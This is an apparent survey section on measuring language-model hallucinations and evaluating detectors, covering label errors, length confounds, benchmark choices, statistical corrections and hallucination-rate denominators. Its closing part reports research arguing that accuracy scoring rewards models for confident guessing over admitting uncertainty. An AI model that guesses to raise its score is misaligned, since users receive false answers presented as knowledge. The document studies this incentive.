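| UniEval consistency | Trained evaluator | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

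The LLM judge was the most consistent, while every other metric scored near or below chance on at least one comparison. Critic did well on all of the BEGIN dialogues, which resemble its training data, but no better than chance on HaluEval. An evaluator who had validated Critic only on BEGIN would have trusted it too much. HaluEval is also an imperfect proxy for human judgement. ChatGPT wrote its hallucinated answers, so a metric can score well by detecting the way ChatGPT writes when asked to invent something.

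Kulkarni and colleagues call some of the apparent successes a mirage. In two of the BEGIN collections, hallucinated responses were far more common than faithful ones. UniEval's consistency score and Knowledge-BERTScore, converted into yes-or-no labels, marked every response in these collections as a hallucination. Their labels were therefore right for most responses and overlapped heavily with those of the better metrics, even though they did not separate hallucinated responses from faithful ones. If 80 percent of responses are hallucinated, a program that flags every response agrees with the human labels 80 percent of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 80 percent, so the program's kappa is zero.

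Kulkarni and colleagues also used the 37 models to test whether the metrics lead to the same conclusions about models, and often they did not. Google's Gemma models tended to decline to answer, which gave them poor scores on Knowledge-BERTScore but good scores from Critic and the LLM judge. An evaluator using only one of these metrics could conclude from the same text that Gemma hallucinated a great deal or hardly at all.

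### Errors in human labels

These comparisons treat human labels as the standard. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), a study of automatic fact-checking metrics, acknowledges that its analysis depends on this assumption and that the labels may be inaccurate or ambiguous. It suggests looking for doubtful labels where a strong metric disagrees with the human label.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for label errors in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document and a label that says whether the document supports it. Four language models judged every example and explained their reasoning. When a model disagreed with the label, three LLM judges checked whether its explanation was complete, coherent and sound. Only the 344 examples that passed all three checks went to human annotators, who took about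 four minutes on each.

In the 344 cases where a well-argued verdict from a model conflicted with the benchmark label, the annotators found that the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. About 16 percent of all the examples were therefore mislabelled or ambiguous, enough to change the ranking of the models that Seo and colleagues tested. The true share may be higher, because nobody inspected the other 1,405 examples, and a wrong label could go unnoticed there if all four models made the same mistake.

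The labelling mistakes were unevenly spread. In one collection of news summaries, Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, which reduced the number of examples labelled as unsupported from 47 to 21. Under the old labels, a detector would have been marked wrong for correctly accepting many of those summaries.

Ambiguity was a bigger problem than error. In the first round, the two annotators assigned to each example agreed only 52.4 percent of the time, although these were difficult cases by design. Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by main cause:

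- **Context (37.7 percent).** The document is incomplete or indirect. It may give only part of a person's name, for example, while the statement gives the full name.
- **Language (29.6 percent).** A word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- **Knowledge (20.1 percent).** The verdict depends on a fact outside the document, such as that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.
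- **Numbers (10.1 percent).** The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, as when the document gives 1000.3 and the statement 1000.

More careful annotators would not resolve most of these cases. An evaluator has to set a rule, such as how much rounding to allow, or leave the examples out. Seo and colleagues left them out, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, where users also ask about ambiguous material.

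Graders also need a rule for answers that express doubt. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination under Valjakka and colleagues' rules, but a grader who marks every answer as correct or incorrect would probably mark it as incorrect. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. If a paper doesn't make the distinction, a detector may get credit for flagging answers in which the model already expressed doubt.

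Kim and colleagues label errors by whether they persist when the question is paraphrased, so the labels depend on how many paraphrases the evaluator tries. About ten paraphrases per question were enough to reach a kappa of roughly 0.8 with labels based on 30. Further paraphrases can move an error out of the persistent class but never back into it, so the share of errors labelled as persistent is an upper limit.

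## Testing a signal against ground truth

An evaluator tests whether a signal tracks errors by running a detector on labelled answers and comparing its scores with the labels. A good result can come from the labels, the choice of answers or the threshold instead of the detector, so a careful test has to rule these out.

### A validation procedure

Suppose the company wants to test a detector on its assistant's answers about meetings. The evaluator would take these steps in order:

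1. Name the target. The evaluator decides whether a flag should mean that an answer is false or that the memo doesn't support it, and how to treat "I don't know". A detector that compares answers with the memo will look poor if the labels come from the calendar.
2. Sample from the intended use. The answers should come from the current assistant and from employees' real questions, because sensitivity depends on the mix of errors and precision depends on how common they are.
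3. Label the answers without seeing the detector's scores. An annotator who sees a high score may look harder for a mistake, which would make the detector seem better than it is.
4. Choose the threshold on separate data. The best threshold for one set of answers partly fits the accidents of that set. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses a validation split for this purpose.
5. Report missed errors and false alarms, with an interval for each. If a detector catches 40 of 50 errors, its sensitivity is 80 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent.
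6. Compare the detector with trivial rules, such as flagging every answer or flagging the longest ones. A detector that does no better than such a rule isn't worth its cost.
7. Repeat the test on new subjects and new models. Probes in particular often fail on unfamiliar data, so a good result on meetings says little about questions on parental leave.

### Word-overlap labels and detector scores

Changing only the labels can change how good a detector appears. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, and labelled each answer in two ways. One method accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, reached 0.3. The other used GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the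 prompt. Eigenscore and eRank measure how widely the model's hidden activations spread.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity's score fell by 0.268. The paper reports this as a 45.9 percent fall, which is the loss divided by the lower score. The usual calculation divides by the starting score and gives about 31 percent. Comparing the loss with perplexity's original lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, may be more useful, and about three-quarters of that lead disappeared. Semantic entropy moved from last in the table to first.

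Only answer length had a larger drop in AUROC in the study. Across the three question sets, the average AUROC on Llama's answers rose slightly when the researchers replaced the word-overlap labels with the judge's labels, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. Labeling by word overlap therefore distorts results but doesn't always inflate them.

The distortion arises because ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores when the reference is short. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave the right year in a twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. The reference was "1813", so the answer scored 0.15 and was labeled wrong. In the test above, only 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers counted as correct by word overlap, compared with 39.0 percent by the judge.

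Labels like these partly measure length, so any detector that also measures length scores better against them. Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.89 with length on Mistral's answers. Duplicating sentences in the answers added no facts, but it raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

They checked both labelling methods against human judgments of 200 of Mistral's answers. In the published table, the judge had a precision of 0.736 and word overlap had a precision of 0.401, and both caught 95.7 percent of the errors. The accompanying text contradicts the table, stating that word overlap has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The table is more plausible because word overlap rejects long correct answers, and these false alarms lower its precision.

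According to an appendix, the researchers picked the 200 cases because the two methods disagreed about them. This can't be true of all 200, since both methods caught nearly all the errors and so must have agreed on most of them. But because the cases were specially selected, the figures don't show how often either method is wrong on ordinary answers.

### Answer length as a rival detector

Length remained a useful signal even with the judge's labels, rivalling some elaborate detectors. When the prompt included worked examples, the average length of ten answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, higher than perplexity (0.635) and Eigenscore (0.694) but lower than semantic entropy (0.732). On Llama, its mean AUROC was 0.721, lower than all three.

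Length predicts errors partly because a longer answer contains more claims, any of which can be false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that for one model, the hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of responses to 85 percent in the longest. An operator can use length as a signal, but counting words takes almost no computation, so a detector that takes more has to improve on the predictions length alone provides.

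Comparing answers of similar length shows whether a detector's signal comes mainly from length. In *U-Space* (2026), reasoning length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as a supervised detector's 0.688. Controlling for length reduced the supervised detector's AUROC to 0.524. The paper's own detector, U-LENS, lost only 1.8 points, so most of its signal came from something other than length.

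A simpler check is to divide the answers into length bands and report a result for each, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. Its detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in four equal bands, ahead of an LLM judge in all of them. Among the longest tenth of answers, the detector scored 0.865 ± 0.080 and the judge scored 0.803 ± 0.106, but that group had only 31 answers, too few to establish which was better.

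A detector that ranks answers well within each length band may still need different thresholds for different bands. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) proposes a detector based on the least confident stretch of an answer. The detector's score depended less on length than a similar score based on the least confident word, but it still raised more false alarms on the longest answers than on shorter ones.

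### Mistakes that labels and detectors share

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the detector and the labels, such as one related to answer length, shifts the AUROC in a consistent direction, so collecting more answers doesn't remove the shift. Replacing word overlap with an LLM judge removes one such bias but may introduce another, such as a shared preference for a certain writing style.

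Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how large this effect can be. They built TRIVIA+, a set of answers based on supplied documents, and had people label the answers for faithfulness. They then scored detectors against these labels and against labels from a language model, which agreed with the people on only 74.9 percent of the answers. They report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. When the model's labels replaced the human ones, an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while a detector fine-tuned on human labels rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. The judge apparently had the same instructions as the labelling model, plus the examples, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes. An evaluator who saw only the model's labels would have concluded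 that the judge was far better, although the two detectors scored similarly against the human labels.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

Two tests can give conflicting results even when they use the same model, questions and judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with GPT-4o mini assigning the labels, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUROC of 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity. *OpenHalDet* reverses the order, with 0.709 for semantic entropy and 0.910 for perplexity. The tests used different prompts, and semantic entropy had ten samples in one and five in the other. *OpenHalDet* also excluded refusals, while *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as hallucinations. In one of that paper's conditions, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up about 27 percent of the answers labeled hallucinations. The published results don't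 show which difference caused the reversal.

Belikova and Rykov express this dependence in a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the score of detector d on benchmark B is

S(d; B) = average over B of μ(Π(d(x, y, e)), ℓ)

The detector d receives an input x, an answer y and some evidence e. Π converts its output into the form the benchmark needs, for example by applying a threshold or combining verdicts on separate claims. The metric μ compares the result with the label ℓ, and S is the average over the benchmark's examples. Changing the examples, labels, conversion or metric can therefore change S even when the detector stays the same.

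The unit of annotation can have a large effect on a detector's score. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences and on which metric is used. Suppose a detector marks "10:00" as wrong in "It starts at 10:00". If an annotator marked "starts at 10:00", the two spans share 5 of 15 characters, for an overlap of 0.33. If the annotator labelled whole sentences instead, the detector scores 1 because it marked the right sentence.

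They also tested the effect on real annotations from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which several people marked the errors in each answer. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. Exact matching credits only identical boundaries, while Span Coverage F1, a metric they propose, credits any marked passage that lies entirely inside an annotated one.

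| Reference | Exact matching | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that most of the others marked | 0.288 | 0.410 |
| Characters that anyone else marked | 0.071 | 0.750 |

Widening the reference lowered one score and raised the other, although the person's marks stayed the same. Span Coverage F1 is also easy to game. A program that marks a single character in every annotated passage scores 1.000, even though it covers only 3.1 percent of the annotated characters. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap.

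### Natural and invented errors

The examples in a benchmark may contain natural errors, which a model made while doing its ordinary task, or synthetic ones, which someone invented for the test. Belikova and Rykov add a semi-natural class, in which the model makes the errors but under conditions that encourage them. In PsiloQA, for example, the model has to answer without the text it needs. Synthetic errors take little work to label, and they let an evaluator cover rare kinds of mistakes.

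The disadvantage is that detectors may learn what invented errors look like. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on HaluEval, where a model wrote wrong answers on request, and on two collections of natural errors. They fine-tuned one detector separately on each collection. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows the F1 of a rule that flags every answer, calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each test.

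| Test set | Errors | Fine-tuned detector | LLM judge | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Invented | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.671 | 0.617 | 0.31 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.694 | 0.52 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on invented errors but missed many natural ones and raised many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the texts, HaluEval's invented answers were separate from the correct ones, but natural hallucinations were mixed in with faithful answers. The detector has nearly the same F1 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, but it beats the trivial rule of flagging everything by much more on RAGTruth. A version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.34 on RAGTruth, barely better than that rule.

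A test set of natural errors can still be unrepresentative. To get enough hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference, so the 35 percent rate of hallucinated answers is partly a result of this selection. Document length also matters, since every detector did worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.702 on documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.504 on the longer ones, and the judge's fell from 0.722 to 0.621. RAGTruth's question-answering documents are too short to show this drop.

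### When most answers are wrong

A detector can appear to work equally well on a new subject just because errors are more common there. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on sentences from biographies and on solutions to problems from a mathematics competition. In one method, GPT-4o checked whether a text agreed with other answers to the same prompt. The method's area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 94.0 on biographies and 93.9 on mathematics.

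Of the 998 mathematics solutions, 861 contained errors, so a detector that assigned scores at random would get about 86. On biographies, where 73 percent of the sentences contained errors, it would get about 73. A detector based on word frequencies scored 85.7 on mathematics, no better than chance. The difference between biographies and mathematics is clearer when the task is to recognise correct answers. GPT-4o scored 74.1 on biographies, where chance is 27, but only 24.3 on mathematics, where chance is about 14.

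Muhammed and colleagues conclude that current methods detect wrong solutions well but struggle to confirm right ones. The difficulty in confirming right solutions is well supported, but the strong results on wrong ones depend a good deal on how many of the solutions were wrong.

### Comparisons of many detectors

*OpenHalDet* is the broadest of these comparisons, with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four models in its main tests. The datasets cover question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. All detectors score the same responses and are evaluated against the same labels, which removes many of the differences that arise when comparing results from separate papers. The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets for eight of the detectors.

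| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a supervised probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND, trained on activations without labels | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| The model's true-or-false rating of its answer | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
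| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CCS, an unsupervised probe | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

SAPLMA and MIND performed best, and were the only detectors of the 16 to average above 0.73 on every model. CCS also reads activations but did worse than perplexity, so access to activations was not enough by itself. Stated confidence was weak throughout. Semantic entropy scored well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024, though their tests used only question answering and elementary word problems, with twice as many samples. It was also slow, taking about 444 seconds to score up to 100 examples in a timing test on the smallest model, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity.

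Averages over datasets hide large differences between tasks. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls but 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries. Results also vary by model. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, two uncertainty scores stayed informative at every answer length on one model but were near or below chance on two others.

Several features of *OpenHalDet* limit what its results establish. It trains supervised probes on other examples from the same dataset it tests them on, so SAPLMA's lead may not carry over to unfamiliar material. GPT-4o mini assigned the labels, and the researchers do not present them as human-certified.

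The benchmark also uses the full test set to decide whether a high or a low score counts as suspect, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. An operator must decide this before knowing which answers are wrong. The benchmark's advantage is small on large datasets but not on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with only 33 test examples for Llama 3.2 3B. The published scores imply that 10 of these had one label and 23 the other. With so few examples, chance typically moves a useless detector's AUROC by about 0.11 in either direction. If the benchmark always picks the favourable direction, such a detector will average about 0.59.

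The researchers estimated bootstrap intervals by repeatedly redrawing the test examples, and these intervals show the same problem. On HumanEval, MIND scored 0.68, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.87. On TriviaQA, which had 1,964 examples, it scored 0.86, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.88.

### Selective answering

An operator usually wants a detector in order to decide which answers to show. Selective answering tests that decision directly. The system keeps the answers that look least suspect and withholds the rest, and the evaluator measures accuracy on the ones it kept. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer. The five answers used earlier to calculate the AUROC, in order from least to most suspect, give these results:

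| Answers kept | Coverage | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Right, right | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Right, right, wrong | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| Right, right, wrong, right | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| All five | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the error rate across all coverage levels. Here the average error rate over the five rows is about 0.20. Withholding answers at random would give 0.40, and a perfect ranking would give 0.13. A more accurate model can also lower the AURC, so detectors need to be compared on the same answers. After controlling for length, *U-Space* found that U-LENS lowered the AURC by 0.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model.

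For a particular use, accuracy at a chosen coverage is easier to interpret than AUROC. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with 500 errors, withholding the 1,350 flagged answers raises accuracy from 95 to 98.8 percent and lowers coverage to 86.5 percent. It also keeps 950 correct answers from employees. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

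A stricter threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers more accurate. *Lowest Span Confidence* reports that all the confidence-based detectors it tested caught few of the errors that models made with high confidence. Suppose the 100 errors that escape the detector are self-consistent and rank among the 5,000 most confident answers. If the operator now keeps only those 5,000 answers, all 100 errors remain, and the error rate rises from 1.2 to 2 percent. An evaluator who plots the risk–coverage curve on labelled answers would see this rise and could choose a less strict threshold.

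## Estimating a hallucination rate

The simplest way for the company to learn how often its assistant is wrong is to draw answers at random, have people check each one against the current calendar, and divide the number of errors by the number of answers. If 20 of 400 answers are wrong, the estimate is 5 percent. A different 400 would probably contain a few more or fewer errors, which statisticians call sampling error. For an error rate e and a sample of n answers, the 95 percent margin is roughly

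margin = 1.96 · √(e(1 − e) / n)

In this case the margin is about 2.1 points, so the true rate probably lies between 3 and 7 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers. The formula fails when errors are very rare. If none of the 400 answers were wrong, it would give a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent (3 divided by the number of answers, a standard approximation).

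The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. The company learns less from 400 claims taken from 40 long answers than from 400 claims taken from separate answers, because one outdated memo can make several claims in the same answer wrong.

The margin of error accounts for random sampling variation, but not for sampling from an unrepresentative set of questions. In Valjakka and colleagues' 900 labelled answers, the hallucination rate was 72.3 percent on HotpotQA and about 30 percent on each of the other two question sets. The overall rate was 44.6 percent because each set supplied about a third of the questions. If HotpotQA had supplied a tenth, the overall rate would have been about 35 percent. Valjakka and colleagues therefore offer their data for comparing labelling methods, not for estimating how common hallucinations are.

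### Correcting a detector's count

People can check only a few hundred answers, while a detector or an LLM judge can label all 10,000. Labelling them all nearly eliminates sampling error but introduces bias. In Valjakka and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 flagged 81 percent of the Llama answers under the support instruction, while the human annotator flagged 44.7 percent. Labelling more answers would not narrow that gap.

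If the evaluator knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Flags come from wrong answers that the detector catches and right answers that it flags by mistake, so

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

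Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 10,000-answer example, the flag rate was 13.5 percent, the sensitivity 80 percent and the specificity 90 percent. The corrected rate is 0.035 / 0.70, or 5 percent.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If specificity falls unnoticed from 90 to 88 percent while the true hallucination rate stays at 5 percent, the detector flags 15.4 percent of answers. An evaluator who still assumes 90 percent specificity gets 0.054 / 0.70, or 7.7 percent, and would wrongly report that the hallucination rate had risen by more than half.

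*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this fragility to the formula's denominator, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. The formula multiplies any mismatch between the detector's assumed and actual error rates by 1/J. The slip above moved the flag rate by 1.9 points, which became 2.7 points after division by a J of 0.70. With a J of 0.2, the same slip would have added 9.5 points. On Llama's answers, GPT-5.4 had a J of 0.33 under the support instruction and 0.78 under the correctness instruction, so a better instruction also makes the correction less sensitive to such mismatches.

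The same paper warns against using one set of sensitivity and specificity figures to compare two models. A judge's specificity might be 90 percent on an older model's answers and 88 percent on a newer model's, perhaps because the newer model writes longer answers. Applying the older model's figures to both would then give estimated hallucination rates of 5.0 percent for the older model and 7.7 percent for the newer one, even if the two were equally accurate.

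*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. A classifier labeled 65,704 pairs of items. On a smaller set with known labels, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Since it wrongly matched about 3.2 percent of dissimilar pairs, any flag rate below 3.2 percent would give a negative estimate, which the researchers replaced with zero. They calculated intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole papers, because pairs from one paper are not independent. They also redrew the sensitivity and specificity, because three mistakes in 94 pairs are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes both figures are the same across all 65,704 pairs, and redrawing can't protect against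 that assumption being wrong.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object that evaluators usually publish a judge's raw score without a correction or confidence interval. The raw score can overstate or understate the error rate. For example, a judge that misses 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones overstates the error rate when fewer than a quarter of answers are wrong, and understates it when more than a quarter are.

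Their interval for the corrected rate includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. They count "correct" as the positive class. With "wrong" as the positive class, as elsewhere here, the variance is approximately

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + e²·s(1 − s)/m_w + (1 − e)²·c(1 − c)/m_r] / J²

where f is the flag rate on n answers, e the true error rate, s the sensitivity measured on m_w wrong answers, and c the specificity measured on m_r right ones. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Running the detector on more answers shrinks only the first term.

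Suppose the company measures its detector on the 400 checked answers, 20 wrong and 380 right, and uses the results to correct the flag rate on 10,000 others. The corrected rate has a margin of 4.4 points, twice as wide as from counting the 20 errors directly. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because 95 percent of the answers are right. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest first labelling about ten each of right and wrong answers, then choosing the mix of further labels that narrows the interval most. In one of their examples, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labelled answers. They also work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone, which depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the true rate.

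Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the automatic ones to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = h + λ(F − F_s)

Here h is the error rate that people found in the checked sample, F_s is the detector's flag rate on that sample, and F is its flag rate on all the other answers. If the detector flags 16 percent of the sample but 13.5 percent of the rest, the sample probably has a higher error rate than the rest, so the formula lowers the estimate. The basic method sets λ to 1. A later refinement chooses λ from the data, so that a weak detector has little influence.

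The table gives the margins of error, in percentage points, that standard formulas produce for 400 checked answers, 10,000 unchecked answers and a true error rate of 5 percent.

| Method | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.9 | 1.1 |

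The company's detector barely improves the estimate of the hallucination rate, and two of the three methods that use it produce worse estimates than ignoring it. The better detector cuts the margin of error nearly in half, which would otherwise require more than a thousand extra human labels. A detector can therefore be good enough to direct reviewers to errors but too weak to help estimate how often they occur.

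The choice between the two methods also depends on what may have changed since people labelled the sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the labelled answers differ from the rest, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased. If the labelled answers date from a month when 20 percent were wrong, the detector would have flagged 24 percent of them. With λ at 1, the estimate for today's answers is 20 + (13.5 − 24), or 9.5 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 5 percent. That advantage holds only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. If the specificity has slipped to 88 percent, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a false 7.7 percent. Having people label a fresh random sample protects against both problems, and prediction-powered inference with such a sample still gives about 5 percent.

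### Choosing the denominator

A hallucination rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and declines 300.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Attempted answers | 100 / 700 | 14.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100 / 400 | 25% |

The first rate is the chance that a question leads to a false answer, and the second is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The third is the chance that the model gives a false answer rather than declining when it doesn't give the right one, and this rate can rise when the model improves. If the model learned the answers to 200 of the questions it had declined, it would have 800 right, 100 wrong and 100 declined. The first rate would stay at 10 percent and the second would fall to 11.1 percent,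 but the third would double to 50 percent.

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test from the company Artificial Analysis, uses the third denominator. In the original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, models answered 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software, without tools. The instructions told them to answer only if confident. A language model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers in these four classes,

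hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The published accuracy and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the other two rates. This table uses results from 2025. All figures are percentages, and the fourth column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, among right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
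| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 50 | 64 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 58 | 26 |

Haiku looks three times as reliable as GPT-5 by the published rate because it usually declined to answer, and so gave far fewer wrong answers. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5.

The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with those from the first version. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The difference means that it got 12 percent of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21 percent it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57 percent, or between 51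 and 63 percent allowing for rounding. About 87 percent of the model's answers graded right or wrong were right, but a reader could easily take the hallucination rate to mean that most of its answers are false.

Two settings of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. Whatever their accuracy, at most about 4 percent of all their answers can be wrong, so they make fewer errors than Fable 5.2 on this test. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8 percent. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1 percent. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining mainly the questions it would get wrong or by declining nearly every question.

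Sampling error affects these figures too. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's accuracy is about 1.5 points. Its hallucination rate is calculated from only about 630 responses, so that margin is nearly 4 points. Grading can also affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, and attributed a slight general rise in scores to more robust grading.

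OpenAI's two GPT-5 figures from ChatGPT traffic measure different things. The first, 4.5 percent, is the share of claims that are incorrect, and the second, 4.8 percent, is the share of responses with a major error. The second leaves out minor errors and counts a response with five major errors once. The grader's 75 percent agreement with people can't be used to correct either rate, because the Rogan-Gladen formula requires separate rates for missed errors and false alarms. Other published rates have unusual denominators, such as the user-flagged conversations in the GPT-6 Astra system card or HalluHard's mixture of claims and whole responses.

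### Does accuracy scoring reward guessing?

The choice of score may affect models' behaviour as well as their measured performance. Accuracy scoring favours a guess over "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this keeps models guessing because developers tune and select them by such scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

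A second model with the same knowledge might guess on the 300 questions the model above declined. If a quarter of its guesses are right, it gets 675 questions right and 325 wrong. The table gives both models' scores per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer and none for declining.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 60 | 67.5 |
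| 1 (net score) | 50 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | −30 |

With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, an answer that has probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is better than declining only if p is greater than L / (1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 make guessing worthwhile only above 50, 75 and 90 percent confidence. Error penalties are an old idea in exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this approach, since a few specialist hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt and do best under every penalty, whereas otherwise a model that often declines does best under some penalties and a model that guesses more does best under others.

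In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an open rubric. They also explain why better training alone won't remove the need to abstain. They prove, in a simplified setting, that after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, it should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training can reduce these errors, and the model can avoid the rest by declining to answer. But some questions have no available answer, so scoring by accuracy would still reward guessing, however capable models became.

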